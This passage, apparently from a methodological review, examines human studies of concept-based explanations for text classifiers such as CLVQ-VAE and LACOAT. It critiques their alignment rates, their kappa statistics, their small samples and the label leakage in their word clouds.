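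To separate the two, Garg and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of correct positive, correct negative, wrong positive and wrong negative predictions. An annotator who always inferred the true sentiment would match only the correct predictions and so score about 50%.

The Bridges review is one of the paper's examples of the model wrongly predicting "negative". In the paper's example of a wrong "positive" prediction, the reviewer concedes that a film "isn't so bad" but complains that it could have been better. The cloud contains "fine", "enjoyed", "decent" and "good". An annotator who goes by those words will guess "positive" and make the same mistake as the model.

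Since 78% is well above 50%, the annotators must have matched some of the wrong predictions. To find the minimum, let *w* be the share of sentences that the model got wrong, *R* the alignment rate on its correct predictions and *W* the rate on its wrong ones. The overall rate is

*A* = (1 − *w*)*R* + *wW*

For a given *A*, *W* is lowest when *R* is 100%, which gives

*W* ≥ (*A* − (1 − *w*)) / *w*

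Nineteen sentences can't split evenly into correct and wrong predictions. If the model was right on ten and wrong on nine, the annotators made 140 guesses about correct predictions and 126 about wrong ones. Even if all 140 matched, the other 68 of the 208 matches must have come from wrong predictions, which is 54% of 126. If the model was right on nine and wrong on ten, the minimum number of matches on wrong predictions is 82 of 140, or 59%.

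The overall score therefore guarantees a match rate of only 54% to 59% on the model's mistakes, which is not much better than chance. The actual rate could be much higher. If annotators matched 90% of the correct predictions in the first split, for example, they matched 65% of the wrong ones. Garg and colleagues conclude that annotators recover the prediction "even when it is wrong". They may well be right, but they don't report the two rates separately, so we can't tell how often this happens.

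A breakdown would also clarify the result for clustering. Annotators could easily score 54% by guessing at random, in which case the clouds would contain no useful information. They could also score 54% by inferring the true sentiment almost every time, because matching all 140 correct predictions and four of the 126 wrong ones gives 144 out of 266. The clouds would then contain a lot of information about the reviews but little about the model's mistakes.

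The 78% score also doesn't estimate how often annotators would match the model's predictions on ordinary reviews, because the sample included so many of the model's mistakes. Suppose the model was wrong on half the sample but is normally right 96.3% of the time. Annotators would score 78% on the sample if they matched every correct prediction and 56% of the wrong ones, and they would then score about 98% on ordinary reviews. They would also score 78% on the sample if they matched 56% of the correct predictions and every wrong one, but their score on ordinary reviews would be about 58%.

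The choice of token may also have helped the annotators. Integrated Gradients selects the token that contributed most to the predicted label, so annotators may be able to guess the prediction from it. Both methods started from the same token, so this doesn't explain why CLVQ-VAE did better than clustering. Showing a third set of annotators only this token would reveal how much the rest of the cloud adds.

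### Simulatability and the need for a baseline

Garg and colleagues' task continues an older practice of testing simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's output with the help of an explanation. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) traces the test to Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who in 2017 proposed forward simulation, the version that Jacovi and Goldberg discuss.

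Unlike the usual simulatability test, the CLVQ-VAE study hides the input. People can often guess a classifier's output from the text alone, so a study that shows the text needs to measure how much the explanation improves their guesses. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does this with a two-phase experiment testing whether people and LLM judges predict better after seeing an explanation. It cites the view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness, but uses the test to measure how useful explanations are.

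For the 2024 version of Zhao and colleagues' HI-Concept paper, four PhD students guessed which of four topics a model had assigned to news articles from a random set of 100. They first saw the plain articles, as a baseline, and then the same articles with highlighted words and topic keywords. GPT-3.5 had condensed each concept's keywords into a short label. The study also included Polyjuice, which generates altered versions of a sentence to work out which words matter.

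| Explanation | Guesses matching the model | Seconds per question | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HI-Concept | 80.5% | 9.3 | 3.5 |
| Polyjuice | 73.5% | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| None | 72.5% | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| ConceptSHAP | 68.5% | 10.6 | 2.7 |

HI-Concept raised the accuracy of the guesses by eight percentage points, while ConceptSHAP lowered it by four. Without the baseline, ConceptSHAP's 68.5% accuracy would have looked like a success, since random guessing among four topics gives only 25%.

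The order of the conditions may have favoured HI-Concept. Participants saw the plain articles first, then ConceptSHAP's explanations, and HI-Concept's last. By then they had read the same articles at least twice, which could have made them faster and more accurate. Practice is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since accuracy fell from the first round to the ConceptSHAP round. Randomising the order, or giving each method to different people, would separate the effect of order from the effect of the method.

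Because Zhao and colleagues chose the articles at random, the sample probably contained few that the model misclassified. The BERT classifier in the 2023 version of the paper was right on 93.75% of AG News articles, so someone who always knew the correct topic would match about 94% of its predictions. Participants could therefore have improved on 72.5% just by getting better at recognising topics. Keywords such as "stocks" and "oil" might help them identify business news without revealing anything particular to the model.

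*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation from counterfactual simulation, a harder test in which people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict what the model will do with a changed input. Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested asking users to edit inputs themselves to change the output. Hase and Bansal instead asked users to predict the model's behaviour on inputs edited in advance, because this is easier to do on a large scale. They knew of no earlier measurement of counterfactual simulatability for machine-learning models.

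For the Bridges review, researchers could show annotators the text, the "negative" prediction and the cloud of copying words. They could then replace "imitation" with "portrayal" and ask annotators what the model would now predict. Annotators would have to decide whether the reference to copying caused the original prediction, since knowing that the cloud leans negative would no longer be enough. Researchers could then run the model on the edited review to check their answers. None of the human studies of CLVQ-VAE, LACOAT, HI-Concept or BERT's clusters included such a task.

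### Asking whether an explanation helps

Yu and colleagues asked annotators to judge LACOAT's explanations. The main text describes four annotators and 50 samples, but the appendix describes 100 samples, with three of the four annotators answering the questions. The published results cover 50 samples, 28 with correct predictions and 22 with wrong ones. Yu and colleagues took the majority answer for the yes-or-no questions and averaged the answers to the other two.

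| Question | All 50 | 28 correct predictions | 22 wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any relation between the input and the concept? (yes / no) | 48 / 2 | 28 / 0 | 20 / 2 |
| Does the concept help you understand the prediction? (helps / neutral / hinders) | 44 / 6 / 0 | 27 / 1 / 0 | 17 / 5 / 0 |
| Does ChatGPT's summary help you understand it? (helps / neutral / hinders) | 17 / 29 / 4 | 16 / 10 / 2 | 1 / 19 / 2 |
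| Does the summary describe the concept accurately? (yes / no) | 22 / 28 | 17 / 11 | 5 / 17 |
| Is the summary relevant to the task? (yes / no) | 23 / 27 | 17 / 11 | 6 / 16 |

The annotators found the concepts much more helpful than the summaries. The first question tests whether a concept seems related to the input, which is close to coherence. The second and third measure whether people feel they understand the prediction. The annotators already knew the prediction, so their answers can't show whether they could have inferred it, and the task doesn't check whether their understanding was correct.

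The summaries were especially unhelpful when the model was wrong, helping in only one of 22 cases. Yu and colleagues found that in most of these cases, ChatGPT reported no relationship between the sentences and the concept. They write that most annotators considered this a hindrance, although the averaged answer was "neutral" in 19 of the 22 cases. They point out that such a response could be a useful warning that the prediction is wrong. An explanation can therefore get a low helpfulness rating for giving no reason, even when the lack of a reason is informative.

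In a second study, four annotators compared LACOAT with Integrated Gradients and with COCKATIEL, another concept-based method. For each of 100 samples, they saw the input, the true label, the predicted label and all three explanations. They scored each explanation from 1 (very useful) to 3 (not useful) and could give several the same score. When Yu and colleagues averaged the annotators' scores, LACOAT was rated at least as useful as both alternatives in 89% of samples. For individual annotators, the figure ranged from 72% to 87%.

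This percentage includes ties, which makes it hard to interpret. If an annotator always gave all three explanations the same score, LACOAT and the other two methods would each get 100%. The share of samples in which LACOAT was strictly better would be more informative.

Annotators also saw LACOAT's explanations for three layers (0, 6 and 12), but saw Integrated Gradients only for layer 0 and COCKATIEL only for layer 12. Yu and colleagues wanted to present each method at its best, and in layer 12 Integrated Gradients would have highlighted only [CLS], which wouldn't help a reader. This is a fair comparison of complete explanations, but it can't show whether people preferred LACOAT's concepts or just the additional layers.

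### Choosing the words that caused a prediction

The 2023 version of Zhao and colleagues' paper describes a different human study. Four PhD students read 100 news articles, each with the model's predicted topic, and selected up to three words that they considered most causal for the prediction. If the topic seemed wrong, their instructions were to choose words that could have produced the mistake.

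Zhao and colleagues treated the chosen words as the correct answer and calculated how much weight each explanation method gave them. For a word *t*, the weight is

*I*(*t*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ *s*ₜᵢ

The sum covers the three concepts most similar to the article. *p*ᵢ is the strength of concept *i* in the article, and *s*ₜᵢ is the importance of word *t* to that concept. The average weight of the words the annotators chose was 0.83 for HI-Concept and 0.41 for ConceptSHAP. In an article about Google's share price, two annotators chose "devalued", "shares", "price" and "google" between them, and HI-Concept highlighted all four.

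The annotators never saw the concepts, so knowing which method was which couldn't bias them. But they also couldn't observe what had caused the model's prediction, so they could only choose words that seemed like good reasons for it. The study therefore tests whether a method highlights the words people expect, which is a form of plausibility, even though the instructions used the word "causal". If the model had relied on an odd cue, such as the name of a news agency, a method that correctly highlighted it would have scored poorly.

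The average also includes only the words that people chose, so a method that highlighted nearly everything in the article could score well.

### Deciding whether a cluster means anything

Dalvi and colleagues showed three annotators a random sample of 279 clusters from BERT's last layer and asked, "Is the cluster meaningful?" The annotators could answer "yes", "no" or "don't know or can't judge", and a final step resolved their disagreements. They accepted 243 of the clusters.

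The annotators saw a word cloud for each cluster, along with the sentences in which the words occurred, and judged whether the cluster was meaningful. If they answered "yes", they also had to name the cluster, for example as words about ice hockey. This makes it harder to approve a cluster on a vague impression. But "meaningful" was defined broadly to include words similar in meaning, grammar or form, so a group of two-digit numbers qualified. Mixing in random groups of words would show how readily annotators find a meaning where none exists.

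For a second question, annotators judged whether two neighbouring clusters, such as American and British rock bands, could form a meaningful larger group. The answer was yes for 142 of 187 pairs. This tests whether the clustering algorithm's hierarchy, as well as its individual clusters, makes sense to people.

The answers to both questions show only whether people find the clusters coherent. Neither question involves a prediction, because the BERT model in this study had no classification task.

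| Study | What raters saw | Task | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Word cloud | Guess the prediction | The cloud carries information about the prediction |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Article, with or without an explanation | Guess the prediction | The explanation improves on reading the article alone |
| Yu and colleagues | Input, prediction and explanation | Say whether the explanation helps | People find the explanation useful |
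| Zhao and colleagues, 2023 | Article and prediction | Choose causal words | The explanation highlights words that people expect |
| Dalvi and colleagues | Word cloud and sentences | Decide whether the cluster is meaningful | People find the concept coherent |

### What raters see and know

A concept's ratings can depend on how researchers draw its word cloud. Dalvi and colleagues made frequent words larger, which draws attention to them even if other words are more typical of the cluster. Filtering out words can also affect ratings. For one negative review, CLVQ-VAE's cloud included "nothing", "barely", "nowhere" and "zero". A filter for common function words could remove "nothing" and "nowhere", which are among the best clues to the prediction.

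A word cloud can also hide information in the cluster. In Yu and colleagues' tests on training reviews, the salient representation at layer 8 of RoBERTa fell in a cluster dominated by the predicted class 92.8% of the time. In Garg and colleagues' study, annotators who saw clouds from LACOAT's clusters matched the prediction only 54% of the time. The studies used different reviews and chose salient tokens differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but part of the gap may come from the display. Nearly all of a cluster's tokens could come from negative reviews even if its most frequent words, such as "scene" or "plot", look neutral. Printing the share of negative reviews beside the cloud would make the prediction easy to guess without changing the concept.

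Hiding the prediction from raters matters because people easily find reasons for an answer they already know. A rater who knows that the model classified the Bridges review as negative can read "parody" and "fake" as complaints about unoriginality. The same rater might read "parody" as praise for a comedy if told that the prediction was positive. Yu and colleagues withheld the label from ChatGPT for this reason, but their human annotators saw the prediction.

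Raters' training and background can also affect the result. Dalvi and colleagues gave their annotators a tutorial with worked examples and told them to look for shared meaning first and shared grammar second. They also added each new cluster name to a list that annotators could use in later rounds. The list made the work faster and the names more consistent, but also encouraged annotators to interpret new clusters in terms of earlier ones.

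The volunteers in both of Zhao and colleagues' studies worked in AI-related fields, and the researchers had told them the purpose of the data collection. Such participants may understand a classifier's typical mistakes better than most users. They may also try harder with the method they think the researchers favour. A study meant to show that explanations help ordinary users would need participants without that knowledge.

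## What does inter-annotator agreement measure?

Inter-annotator agreement compares annotators' guesses with one another, whereas the model alignment rate compares them with the model's predictions. In their word-cloud study, Garg and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which was 0.864 for CLVQ-VAE's clouds and 0.59 for the clustering clouds. They conclude that people interpreted CLVQ-VAE's clouds more consistently, and kappa can support that claim. They also cite the 0.864 to defend the study's small size, but kappa cannot justify a small sample.

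### Observed agreement and chance agreement

Observed agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same answer. It can be high even when the raters never agree on the cases of interest. UCSF's *Reliability and measurement error* gives the example of two radiologists who each mark five of 200 X-rays as abnormal but never pick the same one. They agree that the other 190 are normal, so their observed agreement is 95%.

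Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement we would expect by chance if each rater gave each answer at the same rate as before but independently of the other rater. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. Each radiologist calls 2.5% of the films abnormal and 97.5% normal, so *p*ₑ = 0.025² + 0.975² = 0.951, and kappa is −0.03.

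### Fleiss' kappa, worked through

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any number of raters by counting agreeing pairs. If *n* annotators judge an item and *n*ⱼ of them choose answer *j*, the share of pairs that agree on that item is

*P*ᵢ = Σⱼ *n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Observed agreement is the average of *P*ᵢ over all items. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all answers. In this invented example, four annotators, who form six pairs, guess the model's prediction from five word clouds.

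| Cloud | "Negative" guesses | "Positive" guesses | Agreeing pairs | *P*ᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 of 6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 6 of 6 | 1.0 |
| All | 12 | 8 | 24 of 30 | 0.8 |

For cloud 3, the formula gives (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 3) = 0.5. Of the 20 guesses, 60% are "negative" and 40% "positive", so chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58.

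### The model does not appear in the formula

The kappa calculation used only the annotators' guesses. Suppose the model had predicted "negative" for clouds 1 to 3 and "positive" for clouds 4 and 5. Then 18 of the 20 guesses would match, an alignment rate of 90%. If the model had predicted the opposite for every cloud, the rate would be 10%. Kappa is 0.58 in both cases, and it would still be 0.58 if every annotator reversed every answer.

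Kappa measures reliability, which is how well one annotator's answer could stand in for another's. It doesn't measure whether the answers are true. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about vets who examine dogs' eyes. Two examiners can have a high kappa because both are accurate or because both make the same errors, for instance by misreading the grading guidelines in the same way.

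The two measures diverged for the clustering clouds in Garg and colleagues' study, where the alignment rate was 54% and kappa was 0.59. The alignment rate alone could not rule out random guessing, but 14 people guessing independently at random would have a kappa of about zero. The annotators must have been responding to something they all saw in the clouds, perhaps the reviews' true sentiment, that was a poor guide to the model's predictions in this sample.

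### From kappa to pairs of annotators

Kappa is easier to picture after converting it back to observed agreement:

*p*ₒ = *p*ₑ + κ(1 − *p*ₑ)

Garg and colleagues don't report the split between "positive" and "negative" guesses. If it was even, chance agreement is 0.5 and the formula becomes (1 + κ) / 2. A kappa of 0.864 then means that about 93% of annotator pairs agreed on a typical CLVQ-VAE cloud, and 0.59 means that about 80% agreed on a typical clustering cloud. With a 70–30 split, the figures would be 94% and 83%, so the assumption matters little here.

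Fourteen annotators form 91 pairs. If one annotator dissents, 78 of those pairs agree, or 86%. If two dissent, 67 agree, or 74%. The CLVQ-VAE result is what we would see if the annotators were unanimous on ten clouds and one person dissented on each of the other nine. The clustering result corresponds to one or two dissenters on a typical cloud. The annotators therefore reached a clear majority on most clouds in both sets.

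### How label balance changes kappa

Cohen's kappa is much more sensitive to disagreement when nearly all the answers are the same. Kowalska and colleagues describe two examiners who judged whether 60 dogs were fit for breeding, based on each dog's left eye. Both said "yes" to 52 dogs and "no" to one, and they disagreed on seven. Observed agreement was 88%, but kappa was 0.18. The researchers then altered the data so that both examiners said "yes" to 27 dogs and "no" to 26, and kept the seven disagreements. Observed agreement stayed at 88%, but kappa rose to 0.77.

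The difference comes from chance agreement, which was 86% in the real data and 50% in the altered data. Two examiners who say "yes" to almost everything will agree most of the time whatever they look at. Their agreement can therefore exceed chance by only a little, and seven disagreements remove most of that excess. Fleiss' kappa is affected in the same way. *Measuring agreement among several raters* notes that kappa tends to be higher when raters use all the categories about equally often.

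This affects the published agreement on LACOAT's explanations. Yu and colleagues report a kappa for each of their questions. The table converts the kappas for the three yes-or-no questions, assuming that individual annotators said "yes" about as often as the majority did.

| Question | Majority answers (yes / no) | Kappa | Chance agreement | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the concept related to the input? | 48 / 2 | 0.35 | 92% | 95% |
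| Does the summary describe the concept accurately? | 22 / 28 | 0.47 | 51% | 74% |
| Is the summary relevant to the task? | 23 / 27 | 0.80 | 50% | 90% |

The question of whether a concept was related to the input has the highest observed agreement but the lowest kappa. Annotators gave the same answer to it far more often than to the question of whether a summary was accurate, yet ranking the questions by kappa would suggest that they found the input question harder to agree on.

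The 95% supports the claim that people see a relation nearly everywhere, but the low kappa of 0.35 suggests that they may not agree on the exceptions. The study hardly tests this, because the majority judged only two concepts unrelated. Kowalska and colleagues recommend additional measures that separate agreement on "yes" from agreement on "no". In the real data on dogs' eyes, agreement was 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no". Each figure is twice the number of cases in which both examiners gave that answer, divided by the total number of times the two examiners gave it.

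Dalvi and colleagues reported both observed agreement and kappa for their clusters from BERT. When annotators judged whether a cluster was meaningful, agreement was 91.7% and kappa was 0.61. When they judged whether two clusters could form a larger group, agreement was lower, at 82.1%, but kappa was slightly higher, at 0.64. These values correspond to chance agreement of 79% and 50%. The 50% is puzzling because the reported answers were "yes" for 142 of 187 pairs, which would give about 63%. Dalvi and colleagues may have calculated agreement over a different set of answers, such as all 279 clusters, including those without a second cluster to judge.

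### Agreement with a consensus

The LACOAT figures are also not directly comparable with Garg and colleagues' 0.864. Not every annotator judged every sample, so Yu and colleagues compared each annotator's answers with the consolidated answers and averaged the resulting kappas. Dalvi and colleagues had done the same. This method raises the agreement because the consolidated answer depends partly on the annotator's own answer.

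With three annotators and a majority vote, the size of the effect is easy to work out. If all three agree, each also agrees with the majority. If they split two to one, two of the three agree with the majority, but only one of the three pairs agrees. When the annotators split on a share *s* of the items,

agreement with the majority = 1 − *s*/3

agreement between pairs = 1 − 2*s*/3

Pairs of annotators therefore disagree twice as often as annotators disagree with the majority. For the question about the summary's relevance, 90% agreement with the majority would mean about 80% agreement between pairs, and kappa would fall from 0.80 to about 0.60. Garg and colleagues report nearly the same value, 0.59, for the clustering clouds that they consider less consistent.

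The exact correction is uncertain because the LACOAT paper is inconsistent about the number of annotators. Comparing each annotator with a consensus of the others would avoid the problem.

### Where "moderate" and "almost perfect" come from

Garg and colleagues call 0.59 "moderate agreement" and 0.864 "almost perfect agreement". These labels come from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). The University of York's medical statistics notes, *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, list them alongside a later version by Douglas Altman.

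| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.80 | Almost perfect | Very good |
| Above 0.60, up to 0.80 | Substantial | Good |
| Above 0.40, up to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| Above 0.20, up to 0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| From 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| Below 0 | Poor | – |

Landis and Koch introduced their labels to describe agreement consistently in one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four categories from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same category for 43% of the patients from Winnipeg and 48% of those from New Orleans. The kappas calculated from Landis and Koch's table of counts are 0.21 and 0.30, which are both "fair" on their scale. They call the divisions between labels "clearly arbitrary" and offer them only as benchmarks for discussing that example. They did not derive the boundaries from data on how much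 agreement a diagnosis, or any other use, requires.

The labels also make small differences look important, since Dalvi and colleagues' 0.61 counts as "substantial" and the clustering clouds' 0.59 as "moderate". Kappa also depends on how evenly the answers are split between categories, so the same label can describe very different levels of observed agreement. According to the York notes, how much agreement is good enough depends on what the ratings are for. For comparing word clouds, the observed agreement and the split of answers are more useful than labels like "substantial" or "moderate".

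### Fourteen annotators and nineteen sentences

High agreement also limits how much we can learn from the study's 266 guesses per method about sentences it didn't include. If annotators nearly always agree, a second person's guess about a cloud adds little information, and a fourteenth adds almost none.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the same problem in tests of language models, where several questions may concern one passage or a model may answer one question several times. The usual standard error, which measures how much a result would vary from sample to sample, is calculated as if the answers were independent. Miller corrects it by adding the covariances between answers that share a passage or question. For Anthropic models on the reading-comprehension test DROP, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one.

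Suppose there are *N* sentences with *m* guesses each, every guess has variance *σ*², and any two guesses about the same sentence have correlation *ρ*. Each sentence contributes *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of *ρσ*², so Miller's formula becomes

variance of the average = (*σ*² / *Nm*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

The guesses are therefore worth *Nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Landis and Koch note that kappa is directly analogous to the intraclass correlation, a standard measure of how similar repeated measurements of the same thing are, so kappa can stand in for *ρ*. For CLVQ-VAE this gives

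266 / (1 + 13 × 0.864) ≈ 22

Strictly, *ρ* should be the correlation between whether two guesses match the model, not between the guesses themselves. Using the 78% alignment rate to calculate chance agreement gives a *ρ* of about 0.80 and a total of 23 independent guesses, so correlating the guesses themselves makes little difference.

The table shows how little additional annotators help at this level of agreement.

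| Sentences | Annotators per sentence | Total guesses | Equivalent independent guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 19 | 3 | 57 | 21 |
| 19 | 14 | 266 | 22 |
| 19 | 1,000 | 19,000 | 22 |
| 133 | 2 | 266 | 143 |

### How precise are the alignment rates?

With so few independent guesses, the method of calculating an interval matters. The familiar one adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which relies on the average being roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this on simulated data with known answers. Even with 100 independent questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. With small samples, Miller's correction for groups also gave intervals that were too narrow. For simple proportions, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval for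 a proportion *p* from *n* independent observations is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96 for 95%. Putting the equivalent number of independent guesses in place of *n* gives an approximate interval for each method.

| Method | Alignment rate | 95% interval if all 266 guesses were independent | Equivalent independent guesses | Approximate 95% interval |
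|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLVQ-VAE | 78% | 73% to 83% | 22 | 57% to 91% |
| Clustering | 54% | 48% to 60% | 31 | 37% to 70% |

The clustering guesses give more information because annotators agreed less. CLVQ-VAE's rate is still probably above the 50% expected from guessing, but it could be anywhere from slightly above that to nearly perfect. These intervals are rough. Drawing the sentences from four categories of right and wrong predictions may make the true uncertainty somewhat smaller, while differences between annotators could make it larger. The intervals also apply only to samples with the same unusual mix of right and wrong predictions, not to ordinary reviews.

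### Comparing the methods sentence by sentence

The two approximate intervals overlap, but that doesn't settle whether CLVQ-VAE did better. Both methods explained the same 19 sentences, so the comparison should use the difference for each sentence:

*d*ᵢ = (matches with CLVQ-VAE's cloud − matches with the clustering cloud) / 14

The average difference is 24 percentage points, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the 19 differences divided by √19. Miller recommends paired comparisons like this because some items are easier for both methods, and subtracting removes that shared variation.

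Garg and colleagues don't publish results for each sentence, and the averages are compatible with quite different conclusions. Suppose, for simplicity, that annotators were unanimous on every cloud and matched the model on 15 sentences with CLVQ-VAE and 10 with clustering. If the 15 included all 10, CLVQ-VAE would do better on five sentences and worse on none. The average difference would be 26 points, with an approximate 95% interval from 5 to 48. If CLVQ-VAE instead did better on eight sentences and worse on three, the average difference would be the same, but the interval would run from −9 to 62.

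Even if one method won all five comparisons, the evidence would be modest, because two equally good methods would produce such a one-sided result by chance one time in 16. This is a simple form of permutation test, which suits a small study because it doesn't assume a normal distribution. With the real data, researchers would randomly swap the two methods' results within each sentence many times and count how often the average difference was at least 24 points.

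A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, should also respect the grouping by drawing whole sentences with all their guesses. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this for groups of related test questions. With only 19 sentences, a bootstrap interval may still be too narrow, since Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals did poorly on small samples too. Another option is a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much sentences vary in difficulty. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that the simplest version assumes equal correlation within every group, whereas Miller's formula does not. That assumption would need checking, because some clouds probably produce much more agreement than others.

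### Does high agreement justify a small sample?

In an appendix, Garg and colleagues defend using 19 sentences partly by saying that the kappa of 0.864 provides "strong statistical evidence of reliability at this scale". The kappa is good evidence that the annotators were nearly interchangeable on these clouds, and therefore that the study didn't need more annotators. But the abstract's comparison of 78% with 54% is meant to describe the methods in general, which requires more sentences, because agreement among annotators cannot show that another 19 sentences would give a similar alignment rate.

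If anything, the high kappa weakens the case that the sample is large enough. For a fixed number of sentences and annotators, the more the annotators agree, the fewer independent guesses their answers are equivalent to. If all 14 annotators had agreed on every cloud, kappa would have been 1, and the 266 guesses would have given only as much information as 19 independent ones.

The kappa is an estimate from 19 clouds. In the pattern described above, with ten unanimous clouds and nine single dissenters, replacing one unanimous cloud with an even split would lower kappa from 0.86 to 0.81. Replacing a second would lower it to about 0.75, which is "substantial" instead of "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale.

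The risk of tiring annotators is a good reason to limit how many clouds each person sees, but different people could see different clouds. If each of the 14 annotators still judged 19 sentences per method, with two people per sentence, which is enough to measure agreement, the study would cover 133 sentences with the same work. At the same level of agreement, the 266 guesses would carry about as much information as 143 independent ones, and the uncertainty in CLVQ-VAE's alignment rate would shrink to about seven percentage points either way.

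## Can people agree on a concept the model does not use?

In the word-cloud study by Garg and colleagues, annotators agreed with one another more often than they matched the model's prediction. Based on the published kappa, about 93% of annotator pairs gave the same guess for a typical CLVQ-VAE cloud, while 78% of guesses matched the prediction. This gap means that annotators often made the same mistakes on the same clouds.

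### Shared mistakes

Of the 266 guesses annotators made from CLVQ-VAE's clouds, 58 differed from the model's prediction. If those 58 had been spread evenly across the clouds, about three of the 14 annotators would have guessed wrong on each one, and only 64% of annotator pairs would have agreed.

The 19 clouds give 1,729 pairs of guesses, and a kappa of 0.864 means that at most 118 of those pairs disagree. Most of the 58 wrong guesses must therefore fall on a few clouds. If a majority guessed wrong on only three clouds, at least 16 wrong guesses would fall on other clouds, even if all 14 annotators were wrong on those three. Those 16 produce the least disagreement when seven fall on each of two clouds and two on a third, and even then 122 pairs disagree. Six clouds with a wrong majority would also produce too many disagreeing pairs, because at least 26 of the 84 guesses on them would have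 to be right.

On the remaining four or five of the 19 sentences, most annotators made the same wrong guess, and at least 83% of the guesses did not match the model. For the clustering clouds, where about 80% of pairs agreed and 54% of guesses matched, the same calculation gives between six and eleven such sentences.

Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong about what a model predicted. If a classifier counts "parody" against a film, annotators who enjoy parodies may all guess "positive" from a word cloud that explains a negative prediction. Their accuracy also doesn't show whether the model used the concept. Here they misread a concept that affected the prediction, but they can also guess correctly from one that had no effect.

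### Ordinary meanings

People agree that "dull" and "awful" belong together because they speak the same language, and they would agree even if the words came from a thesaurus. Dalvi and colleagues' annotators, for example, agreed 91.7% of the time about clusters from a BERT model that had no classification task.

A classifier can also learn to ignore sentiment words. Suppose many film reviews end with a score such as "2/10", and the classifier learns to use only the score. Its earlier training on general text could still give "dull", "awful" and "tedious" similar activations, so a clustering algorithm would group them. Annotators shown a word cloud of the group would all guess "negative". Their guess would usually match the classifier's prediction, because reviewers who call a film dull tend to give it a low score. Yet deleting "dull" from a review would leave the prediction unchanged.

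### Revealing the label without the reason

In the "2/10" example, the cloud reveals the prediction because its words come mostly from negative reviews, which is a case of label leakage. A concept that leaks the label can help people guess what the model predicted without helping them understand why.

With LACOAT's last-layer concepts, people could easily agree on a concept the model does not use. For RoBERTa on film reviews, Yu and colleagues found that 95% of these concepts drew at least 90% of their tokens from one class. For the salient representation's cluster, that class was nearly always the predicted one, so anyone who can tell which class a cluster belongs to can name the prediction almost every time. The 400 clusters may differ in many ways, but guessing the prediction requires only telling positive from negative. If the right cluster is negative, replacing it with any other negative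 cluster would leave the guess the same.

Leakage varies between models. By the same 90% rule, 78% of BERT's last-layer clusters and 67% of Llama 2's came from a single class. Llama 2's salient representation lay in a cluster of the predicted class only 71% of the time. People might therefore guess RoBERTa's predictions more easily than Llama 2's because RoBERTa's clusters are purer, even if the explanations were equally accurate.

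CLVQ-VAE's codebook has the same property to a lesser degree. For RoBERTa on film reviews, for example, the word "simply" goes to vector 49 in a review that calls an actor "quite simply terrible", but to vector 246 in one that calls a film "simply an eminently enjoyable entertainment". Vector 49 draws 93% of its tokens from negative reviews, and vector 246 draws 94% from positive ones. About three quarters of the content words that Garg and colleagues examined for this model split by class in a similar way.

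The researchers take this as evidence that the codebook represents concepts rather than surface words. It does rule out a codebook that records only which word is present. But "simply" means much the same thing in both reviews, and the difference lies in the words around it. By layer 8, a token's representation includes some information from its context, so the vectors may be recording the sentiment of the passage. Both readings also fit the paper's finding that, among pairs of film reviews with similar vocabulary, the typical overlap in codebook vectors was 4.3 times as high when the two reviews had the same label.

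Leakage can also raise perturbation scores. Suppose the first number in a sentence representation represents a review's sentiment and the second represents how much the review is about copying. The classifier uses only the first number and predicts "negative" when it is below zero. A cluster of copying words comes mostly from negative reviews, so its average is (−2, 1). The review's own representation is (−1, 1).

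| Direction removed | Result | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 1) | Negative |
| The whole concept vector, (−2, 1) | (0.2, 0.4) | Positive |
| Its copying part only, (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | Negative |
| Its sentiment part only, (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Undecided |

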